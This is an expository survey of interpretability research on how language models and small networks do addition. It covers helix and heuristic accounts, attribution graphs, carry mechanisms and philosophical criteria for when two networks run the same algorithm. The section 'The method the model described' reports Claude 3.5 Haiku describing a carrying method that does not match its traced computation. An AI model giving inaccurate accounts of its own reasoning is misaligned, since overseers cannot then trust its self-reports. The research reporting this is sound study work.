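*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that language models add by one periodic procedure. The study tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. In each model, the vector for a number *a* could be closely approximated using nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine of *a* for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a straight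 line makes a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's nine-quantity fit for a, and measured how much this raised the logit of a + b. The real vector for a raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the circles without the line by 6.83, and a polynomial with equally many terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect, so having nine adjustable quantities doesn't by itself explain the result.

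They then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b from them.
3. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 216° and 324°, since neighbouring numbers are 36° apart. They add to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add to 342°, the position of 95.

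Suppose the four circles have equal weight, and an answer's score is the sum of the cosines of its angular distance from 95 on each circle. The right answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours, 94 and 96, score 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because only the circle of period 100 separates them from 95. 195 also scores 4, because it falls at the same point as 95 on all four circles, so the model needs the straight line, or some other measure of size, to reject it.

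GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If missed carries caused the low answers, those answers should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of that kind. The final logits usually had a strong wave of period 10, so they attribute the errors to the last step, where answers 10 apart compete.

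They also offer a reason for using circles. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. Yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got over 80% of them right. On a circle with a short period, neighbouring numbers lie far apart, so a small error is less likely to change the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure Clock because it produces a helix for a + b, which is a broader use of the name than in the small networks. Pizza also ends with the direction of a + b, so finding that direction doesn't show which of the two produced it. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected the neurons to use the angle-addition identities but report that they couldn't isolate that step.

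### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each cover some of the cases.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of inputs. One neuron responded to subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raised the score of 158 along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other neurons responded when the first number was even, or when an input or answer had a particular remainder. No single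 neuron picked out 158, but many of them each raised its score slightly.

The researchers sorted neurons into these types automatically, assigning a neuron to a type when its strongest inputs overlapped enough with those the type's rule predicts. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the sums its rule covers by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

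Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved throughout training and found no earlier method that the rules had replaced. The rules already explained most of the success of the first copy that could do arithmetic well, which was saved after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. The final set of rules then formed gradually.

The rules also help explain why the models fail. In Llama3-8B, problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but together those neurons favoured the right answer slightly less. The model seems to have rules for the hard cases, but they sometimes fail to respond when they should or favour the right answer too weakly.

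### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. A neuron in a large model often takes part in many unrelated computations, so they replaced the model's neurons with 30 million substitute units, called features, trained to reproduce the neurons' effects while staying mostly switched off. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

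The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. One used approximate sizes. Features for a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only last digits. A feature for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed into a feature for sums ending in 5.

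The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer, although neither could do so alone. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the estimate of size can be wrong by almost 5 without causing a mistake. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is 10 too low. The estimate uses 36 and 59 whole, instead of 30 and 50, so it already allows for the units and no separate step carries a 1.

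The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. A single neuron can't easily skip this lookup and respond directly to the sum. Suppose its input adds one quantity that depends on a to another that depends on b, and it switches on above some threshold. If it is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the inputs for the second two add up to the same total as the inputs for the first two. So it can't respond to every way of making 5 without also responding to some other sum. To pick out a single sum, a network has to combine several neurons, as the small networks did when they spread the answer over many.

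The same table entry is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the entry affects the answer even in a problem that doesn't look like arithmetic.

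The graph is less certain than this experiment because it describes the substitute features, which reproduce the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, but do not claim to know how common they are.

### The method the model described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced how the model had produced 95 from this longer prompt, they found the same features as before.

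The reply is partly right, since the model does use a stored result for 6 + 9. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or adding 3, 5 and 1, and the reply leaves out the estimate of size. The graph is incomplete, so it can't entirely rule out a hidden carry, but it does show a different route that is enough to reach the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and most people describe carrying. It learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the computation. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat using such different mechanisms in parallel as one way these models differ from human thinkers.

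### One procedure or many rules

The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement between the helix account and the bag of heuristics, but not all of it, because both studies covered GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J, where their account fits best, while Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama3-8B. In the closely related Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had a weaker effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses additional methods, perhaps because its neurons multiply two signals together, which GPT-J's don't. Llama3.1-8B was the most accurate of their three models at addition, even though the helix account fits it worst.

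The range of numbers also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers only up to 99, and found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on numbers up to 1,000, and rules about broad ranges are more useful over that wider span.

Much of the conflict, though, comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron whose input is a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5 is part of a periodic procedure, and it also counts as a rule for sums ending in 5. The results of the experiments that switched off neurons by rule fit both descriptions. In the small networks that Yip and colleagues studied, removing the neurons that prefer a particular direction would also mostly harm the sums that depend on them, even though all the neurons belong to one procedure.

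When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with sums of waves and straight lines, the model kept roughly 75% of its original performance, so their fits leave room for something besides waves. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but regard them as one part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that Clock may be "one method of an ensemble". Researchers still dispute how much the waves contribute, and whether parts that estimate size and parts that determine remainders should count as one algorithm.

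The studies also disagree about whether attention or neurons do more of the computation. In GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues found that attention was more important than neurons for the exact remainder. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention mostly moved information and that neurons did the adding. The studies used different tests on different models, and only GPT-2-XL had extra training on sums. Filtering the output of attention also removes information that attention has only copied, so a large loss of accuracy doesn't prove that attention computed the remainder.

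### Longer sums and newer models

Studies from 2026 don't settle the matter, because some examine different tasks and others examine only the models' answers. Many newer models split numbers into single digits, and Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both warn that such models may need other methods. These models write an answer's leftmost digit first, so they have to predict any carry from the columns to the right.

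Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They describe each answer digit by two quantities. The first is the sum of the digits in its own column. The second, which they call the carry potential, measures how much the columns to the right contribute:

carry potential = (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + …

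The true carry is the potential rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds to 5, and adding the carry gives 6. The full answer is 651.

In the last layer, vectors with the same column sum lay along a continuous path, ordered by carry potential. Mistakes clustered between the stable points on these paths. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds it, so a value just below 1 can wrongly produce a carry. Like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, this proposed mechanism combines an exact digit with an approximate quantity. But the evidence comes mainly from plots and from small classifiers trained to read information out of the vectors, so it shows more about what the last layer contains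 than about how earlier layers computed it.

Mistakes by larger models are consistent with this picture. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on sums of increasing length, and all of them did badly on long ones. Some errors came from misaligning the two numbers, and others from getting a borderline carry wrong, either by carrying from a column that added to 9 or by failing to carry from one that added to 10. Together, these two kinds of mistake made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Noisy rounding would produce the borderline errors, but so would an unreliable version of the school method, and the paper doesn't examine the models' internal computations.

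Other work finds steps closer to the school method. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides five-digit addition into adding a column, using a carry and passing one on, and finds that a transformer learns each answer digit independently. Because the paper starts with steps taken from human arithmetic, it is more likely to find those steps than a different method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication stores an explicit carry at a blank token placed before each digit of the answer. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic carry because their training text never required them to learn one. That would explain the difference, but a small model trained only on multiplication can't show what a large one would learn from different text.

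## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

The dispute over Clock and Pizza is partly about facts, such as what attention does in Model B, and partly about what "the same algorithm" means. Two procedures might count as the same because they give the same answers, produce the same logits, pass through the same intermediate representations, use the same basic operations or follow the same general template. These criteria give different verdicts:

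| Criterion | Clock and Pizza as formulas | Model B and Model A as trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same, if p is odd | Same |
| Logits | Different: only Pizza's depend on a − b | Different |
| Intermediate representation | Different: a circle for Clock, a disc for Pizza | Same disc at the first layer of neurons |
| Basic operations | Different: products for Clock, absolute values for Pizza | Disputed |
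| Template | Same | Same |

Requiring two networks to give the same answers is too weak a test, because a stored table of all 3,481 sums would pass it. It would be too strict to require matching logits as well. When Sager and colleagues trained networks by one method from different random starts, the logits had an average correlation of only 0.446, so nearly every run would count as a new algorithm. Comparing intermediate representations gives different results at different stages of the computation. Clock and Pizza start from the same circles, differ in the middle, and match again in the direction of the sum once Pizza has doubled its angle. The remaining candidates are operations, which Zhong and colleagues emphasised, and templates, which McCracken and colleagues prefer.

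### Marr's levels and strong equivalence

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps between them. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out those steps, which in a neural network are the weights and neurons. Networks that add modulo 59 compute the same function with different weights, so the dispute is about the algorithmic level.

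Marr's scheme doesn't settle whether two networks run the same algorithm, because people can describe an algorithm in more or less detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a common way to train networks. The Adam method is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Two programs can match at one level of detail and differ at the next.

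The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. Clock and Pizza are different algorithms by this standard, because learned attention can multiply in one step and constant attention can't.

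Strong equivalence may be too strict a standard for the universality hypothesis. Networks of different designs have different basic operations, so they could hardly ever be strongly equivalent, and the hypothesis would fail across designs by definition. Pylyshyn also relied mainly on how the time people take varies from problem to problem, but these networks take the same number of steps for every sum. The margin could serve as a substitute, since it varies with a − b in Pizza but not in Clock.

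### Why no single criterion works

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule for deciding which programs implement the same algorithm can match how people use the word "algorithm". Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which gives the pairs (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, even though the subtraction version takes more steps and needs no division.

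Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on the machine. On a very simple computer that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and repeated-subtraction versions become the same program. Multiplication in small networks raises the same difficulty. With Gromov's weights, a network produces a wave in a + b by squaring a sum, and whether that counts as multiplying depends on which operations we treat as basic.

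Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison, as Blass and colleagues conclude. For example, a program that needs another program's output can store all of it, which saves time, or recompute each character when needed, which saves memory. An engineer whose machine has little memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty might call the difference a detail.

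Small changes to an algorithm can add up to a different one, even with one judge and one purpose. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with all the papers in one stack it is insertion sort. Adding one paper to each stack hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such additions turn mergesort into insertion sort. So two programs may each count as running the same algorithm as a third but not as each other, which would rule out a precise grouping of programs by algorithm.

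A similar chain connects Pizza's logits to Clock's, with no obvious point at which to stop calling the network a Pizza. In the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, a wave at twice the main frequency strengthened the pairs on which Pizza is weak. Without it, the logit for the weakest possible pair is zero. If the term it adds has 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.42 times the weight of the main term, the weakest pair's logit is 11%, 25%, 42% or 59% of the strongest pair's, respectively.

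Later papers have proposed more precise definitions. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of a program's steps, so two programs written differently can express the same algorithm. To apply this definition to networks, we would have to decide which steps to record. Blass and colleagues had remarked that programs have no natural measure of distance between them, and a later paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), defines one. A distance suits gradual cases like the one above better than a yes-or-no answer does, but someone still has to choose what it measures.

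### What a shared template must exclude

McCracken and colleagues' comparison with breadth-first search is useful because the definition of breadth-first search clearly excludes some programs. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. Breadth-first search visits A, B, C, D, E, whether the program keeps the points still to be visited in a linked list or a queue. If the program always takes the most recently added point next, it visits A, C, E, B, D instead. This order of visits makes it depth-first search, a different algorithm, even though the code may differ by a single line.

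Clock and Pizza fit the comparison less well. Replacing a list with a queue never changes which problems breadth-first search solves, but replacing Clock with Pizza on a single circle does change which sums can be computed. With p = 12, for example, Clock can add 1 and 7 but Pizza can't. McCracken and colleagues could reply that their template describes a whole network, in which several frequencies together handle the input pairs that any one of them handles poorly.

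The approximate-coset template requires a few frequencies, neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and an output that sums the neurons' contributions. A pure Clock would also satisfy it, because a neuron that responds to a wave in a + b is active for a run of neighbouring answers. The evidence against Clock is therefore the disc in Model B's first layer, not the model's fit to the template.

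The template does exclude some networks, though. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct circles, each with 59 starting points and at most 59 run lengths, so at most about 101,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of numbers are approximate cosets. A neuron that switched on for an arbitrary set of answers would therefore almost certainly not fit the template. Neither would a stored table, nor a network that added a and b as ordinary numbers and subtracted p when the total was too large.

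The theory excludes much less in deeper layers, where it allows neurons to respond to any combination of approximate cosets. Subtracting a run of three numbers from a run of four leaves a single number, so these combinations can produce any pattern. The theory is restrictive because it requires a small number of frequencies and simple waves in the first layer. Without these two requirements, every network that solved the task would fit the template, and finding it in a new network would no longer be a discovery.

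### One computation in circuits of different sizes

Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 in two ways, which produced different circuits but roughly the same algorithm. Ordinary training gave some first-layer neurons much more training signal than others, and weight decay then shrank the neurons that received little until about 84 of the 256 did almost nothing. The altered version gave every neuron the same amount of signal and left the direction of each signal unchanged.

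They measured the size of the circuit by its effective number of neurons:

effective number = (sum of outgoing weight lengths)² / (sum of their squares)

Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective number of 2. This is the measure that rose from about 154 to 254 with equal credit. The two kinds of network also behaved differently when damaged or retrained:

| | Ordinary credit | Equal credit |
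|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Average accuracy as random deletion rises from 0 to 80% of neurons | 67.4% | 77.0% |
| Neurons deleted, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, weakest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

A network trained on subtraction from scratch needed 1,410 passes, so experience with addition helped only the concentrated circuit. Much of the benefit came from its idle neurons, which were free to learn something new. When Sager and colleagues removed these neurons before training on subtraction, learning took 1,204 passes instead of 652 in a matched comparison. The difference between the two circuits matters to someone who wants to compress or retrain a network, or protect it from damage, even if the algorithm is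 the same.

The circuit can change while the network keeps working. Sager and colleagues switched a network to equal credit after it had learned addition. Within 300 passes its effective size rose from 60% of the layer to more than 95%, and accuracy stayed above 98%.

How far the algorithm stayed the same is less certain. A sum of cosines of a + b − c, fitted to each network's logits, got every held-out pair right but explained only 57% of the variance with ordinary credit and 42% with equal credit. Comparing the networks with one another gives better evidence. The logits of networks trained by different methods had correlations of 0.427 to 0.467, much like the 0.446 between networks trained by the same method. But the equal-credit networks spread the computation over more frequencies. With only the six strongest input frequencies left, they got 69% of sums right, compared with 86% for ordinary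 networks. The results therefore support a shared template, a periodic computation, more than a procedure that is the same in every detail.

### Many explanations of one network

Even after people agree on a criterion, the evidence may fit several algorithms. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, the smallest possible version of the task.

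The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for an exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave every right answer on their own. They then found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates. Even a single neuron can be read as different gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5.

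They also searched in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four functions. Addition modulo 59 has far more inputs and answers than XOR, which should rule out many readings, but the networks that learn it are also far wider.

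The search for matching intermediate steps relies on causal abstraction, a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. Formally, one needs a translation τ from network states to algorithm states and a translation ω from changes to the network to changes to the algorithm, such that

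τ(result of running the network with change i) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(i)

for every change i that ω covers. The usual change is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. If certain neurons carry the sum, replacing their activations during 10 + 3 with those from 2 + 4 should make the network answer 6.

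Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm then depends on which translations one allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a system that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether the first pair match. It also computes the final answer, whether the pairs both match or both differ, directly from all four inputs. A second system checks each pair separately and then compares the results. One can translate the first system into the second, even though they look like different algorithms. To do so, one defines a new variable that records whether the first system's two computed values are equal, which is always the same as whether the second pair match.

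Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it, under certain assumptions. The most important is that every layer still contains enough information to identify the network's input. A network that adds its embeddings slightly violates this assumption, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 produce the same sum of embeddings.

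Experiments gave similar results. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", where the model must name the other person introduced earlier. With flexible translations, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. They scored the translations on examples not used to train them, so holding out examples doesn't remove the problem. In practice, flexible translations don't always succeed. On a different task, one of the three candidate algorithms never scored much above 50%.

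The same problem arises with Clock and Pizza. For 10 + 3 modulo 12, a translation that doubles the angle of Pizza's midpoint from 15° to 30° and stretches its length to 1 gives Clock's point for the answer. This works for every pair of inputs if the modulus p is odd. With such a translation, one could find Clock's intermediate step in a pure Pizza network. Swapping that step between inputs would change the answer as it would in a Clock network, but the translation itself would have done the computation that distinguishes the two procedures.

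### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is that explanations needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, a second explanation that does the same may be harmless. This reply works less well for Clock and Pizza, because they make different predictions about which sums fail when only one circle is left.

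Another reply is to keep the translation simple, for example by using a linear one, which only takes weighted sums. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with the largest language model, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained and could do the task. Requiring linearity would also rule out the trick with Pizza's midpoint, because no weighted sum doubles an angle. But networks may store some information in ways that a linear translation can't recover. Preferring the smallest circuit is no better a guide. Méloux and colleagues found that size didn't single out one explanation, and Sager and colleagues' results show that circuit size depends on the training method.

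Geiger and colleagues recommend addressing the question through generalisation and prediction. A translation between a network and an algorithm deserves more trust if it was fixed in advance and correctly predicts the effects of new kinds of change to the network. Méloux and colleagues also suggest using several criteria together, along with stricter causal tests that account for the parts of a network an explanation leaves out. The same translation should fail on networks with random weights, and rival algorithms should be tested with equally flexible translations.

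For Clock and Pizza, the most direct experiment would investigate why Model B's accuracy on a single circle doesn't depend on a − b, which is still unexplained. Researchers could fix each attention head at its average weights and repeat the single-circle test. If Model B then failed on nearly opposite pairs, its attention had been supplying products that Pizza lacks, which would support two algorithms. If nothing changed, they could also remove the weaker waves at twice the main frequency. If Model B failed only then, that would suggest it runs Pizza and uses those waves to correct Pizza's errors.

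Swapping activations between pairs with the same sum would show where the dependence on a − b disappears. Modulo 59, both 10 + 11 and 25 + 55 give 21, but on a circle with k = 1 the first two numbers are neighbours and the other two are nearly opposite. If the activations contain only Clock's point for the sum, swapping them should change nothing. If they contain Pizza's midpoint, replacing the first pair's activations with the second's should cut the circle's contribution to the right answer from nearly full size to about 3% of full size. Swapping just after attention, and again after the neurons, would distinguish a network that multiplies early from one that evens out its logits later. The test has to measure logits because, with several circles, the network could still answer correctly in both cases.

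Training networks at many attention rates between 0 and 1 would test whether the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found is abrupt. A sudden jump in the neurons' phases, or in the strength of their waves in a + b, would be evidence that the networks use two different procedures. A gradual change would fit the account in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, where networks differ in how far their phases have moved apart. But it wouldn't prove that networks at the two extremes use the same algorithm, since mergesort can also be changed in small steps into insertion sort, which is a different algorithm.

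## Which principle each network captures

Clock, Pizza and the group circuits each use a regularity that connects many sums, so the network doesn't have to store each sum separately. The regularities differ, and one can compare them without first deciding which networks run the same algorithm.

### What each method uses and what it leaves out

Clock uses the fact that a sum stays the same when one number goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1. On a twelve-hour circle, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 9 + 4 all end at 30°, as does 0 + 1, so neither the original pair nor the number of full turns can be recovered from that point. This describes the formula better than it describes any trained network. Zhong and colleagues only conjecture that Model B maps all pairs with the same sum to one point, and the disc in its first layer of neurons means that any such merging happens later.

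Pizza relies on the fact that the two points in every pair with a given sum are mirror images across the same line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line identifies the sum. The position of a pair's midpoint along the line depends on a − b, which is irrelevant to the answer.

A short lemma by Zhong and colleagues shows that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times a function of a + b. However it is trained, a network that starts by adding the two embeddings therefore needs a further, nonlinear step to remove the dependence on a − b on a single circle.

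The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem uses the fact that the remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of the two numbers. The approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues use the weaker fact that numbers close together on a circle have sums close together. Adding increases the uncertainty. If a neuron locates a and b each to within one step, it locates the sum only to within two, so three candidates for each input leave five for the sum.

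For permutations, the matrix account uses the fact that carrying out two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry. Coset counting uses a more local fact, since each test checks only where the product ab sends a single object. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found treats every pair of inputs the same way, like the Clock formula and unlike the Pizza formula.

### What relabelling leaves open

None of these principles involves counting order. With p = 7, multiplying every token by 3 turns 2 + 4 = 6 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct modulo 7. Since 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), this holds for every sum, so the addition table stays the same. Any nonzero multiplier has this effect when the modulus is prime, so modulo 59 there are 58 ways to label the tokens, including the usual one, that give the same table.

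Relabelling the training pairs, the answers and the random starting weights in the same way produces the same trained network with its tokens renamed. Both versions are equally likely to arise by chance, so training is no more likely to produce frequency 1, which puts the tokens in counting order, than any other frequency. McCracken and colleagues use the same fact when they relabel neurons of different frequencies to compare them. Model A's three main circles put the tokens in three different orders, none of which is counting order.

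The token 0 keeps its place under every relabelling that preserves the addition table, because adding it changes nothing. The table doesn't distinguish 1 from the other nonzero tokens. In ordinary addition, 1 is the only positive whole number that isn't the sum of two smaller positive ones, so a full record of ordinary sums fixes the counting order. This property doesn't carry over to addition modulo 7, where 3 + 5 = 1.

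It seems right that these networks capture the cyclic group with p members and that the order of the numbers comes from the researcher's labels. The task contains only the group's structure, so the networks haven't failed at it, but "adds numbers" is too strong a description. The argument is weaker when the modulus isn't prime, because fewer relabellings work. Modulo 12, the only multipliers are 1, 5, 7 and 11, and 6 can be identified from the table as the only nonzero token that gives 0 when added to itself. The argument is also weaker when the researcher gives the tokens an order from the start, because training can use that order.

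Permutations can also be relabelled without changing their composition table. Renaming the objects does this, and with six objects there are 720 further relabellings, which turn a swap of two objects into three swaps at once. When a network is trained on unordered tokens, nothing in the training favours either reading, so even "where this object goes" is partly the researcher's description.

### Kripke's problem

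Relabelled tables agree on every sum but differ in what the symbols stand for. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a problem about rules that agree on every sum so far but differ on later ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this problem to language models. In the example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 answers 125 to 68 + 57. A rule called "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's earlier answers fit quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what fact makes it true that the person meant plus.

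The sceptic can grant that the person will say 125 and still ask what makes 125 correct, so this differs from ordinary doubt about predicting the future. If we point to the person's disposition to say 125, the sceptic can reply that we must first show it is a disposition to add and not to "quadd". Kripke answered that a community's practice of correction settles which continuation counts as right. Barman and colleagues object that a model under test is not subject to such a practice and is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgments. The practice also doesn't establish what ability produces the right answers.

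Much of the problem disappears for a small network, because researchers can run all 3,481 sums modulo 59 and would detect a quus-like rule that differs from addition only on held-out pairs. The sceptic's question remains for numbers outside the table. The network's answers fit both a rule that wraps every whole number at 59 and a rule that gives 5 whenever an input is 59 or more. The network has no token for 59, so it can't follow or break either rule there. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues more generally that one network can conform to several sets of rules, and that networks conforming to the same rules can work very differently inside.

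He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, study learners whose inputs can grow. In binary column addition, each step needs only two bits and a carry, which have eight possible combinations however long the sum is. A learner that uses only these encounters no new combinations in a long sum, while one that also uses the column's position encounters new values as soon as the sum is longer than those in training. He and Wu prove that if a learner of the first kind is right on all inputs up to some finite size, it is right on every input its memory can hold.

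Learning addition can require longer training inputs than one might hope. A machine trained on binary sums with up to ten symbols of input fitted those sums but departed from addition on longer ones, more often in the higher bits. It had learned a quus, a function that matches addition on some sums and differs from it on others. Machines trained on up to twenty symbols got between 99.2% and 100% of sums of two 100-bit numbers exactly right.

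He and Wu also devised a test that needs only short inputs. They gave some machines a count of the steps taken so far and then shifted the count, which should make no difference to a machine that ignores position. When the task was to evaluate expressions modulo 5, the shift changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and the same machines' accuracy fell to between 29% and 67% at length 500.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) takes a related approach to functions on lists, looking for symmetries that constrain how a function extends from short lists to long ones. Both approaches explain how finite experience can determine what a learner will do. They don't fully answer Kripke's sceptic, because they assume that plus is the correct continuation.

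### Unseen pairs and predictable errors

The usual evidence that a network has more than a stored table is its accuracy on pairs it never trained on. Zhong and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs, about 700, but the training set contained the reverse of roughly four in five of those. A table that looked up b + a whenever a + b was missing would therefore get nearly 80% of the held-out pairs right. The successful networks also got the other 150 or so right, where neither order was in training, and that takes more than a table and the rule that order doesn't matter.

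When only one circle was left, Model A failed at particular differences between a and b, as the geometry of midpoints predicts. A lookup table with gaps would instead fail on whichever pairs were missing, so Model A's errors are evidence that it uses the mirror symmetry. They also indicate where that principle fails.

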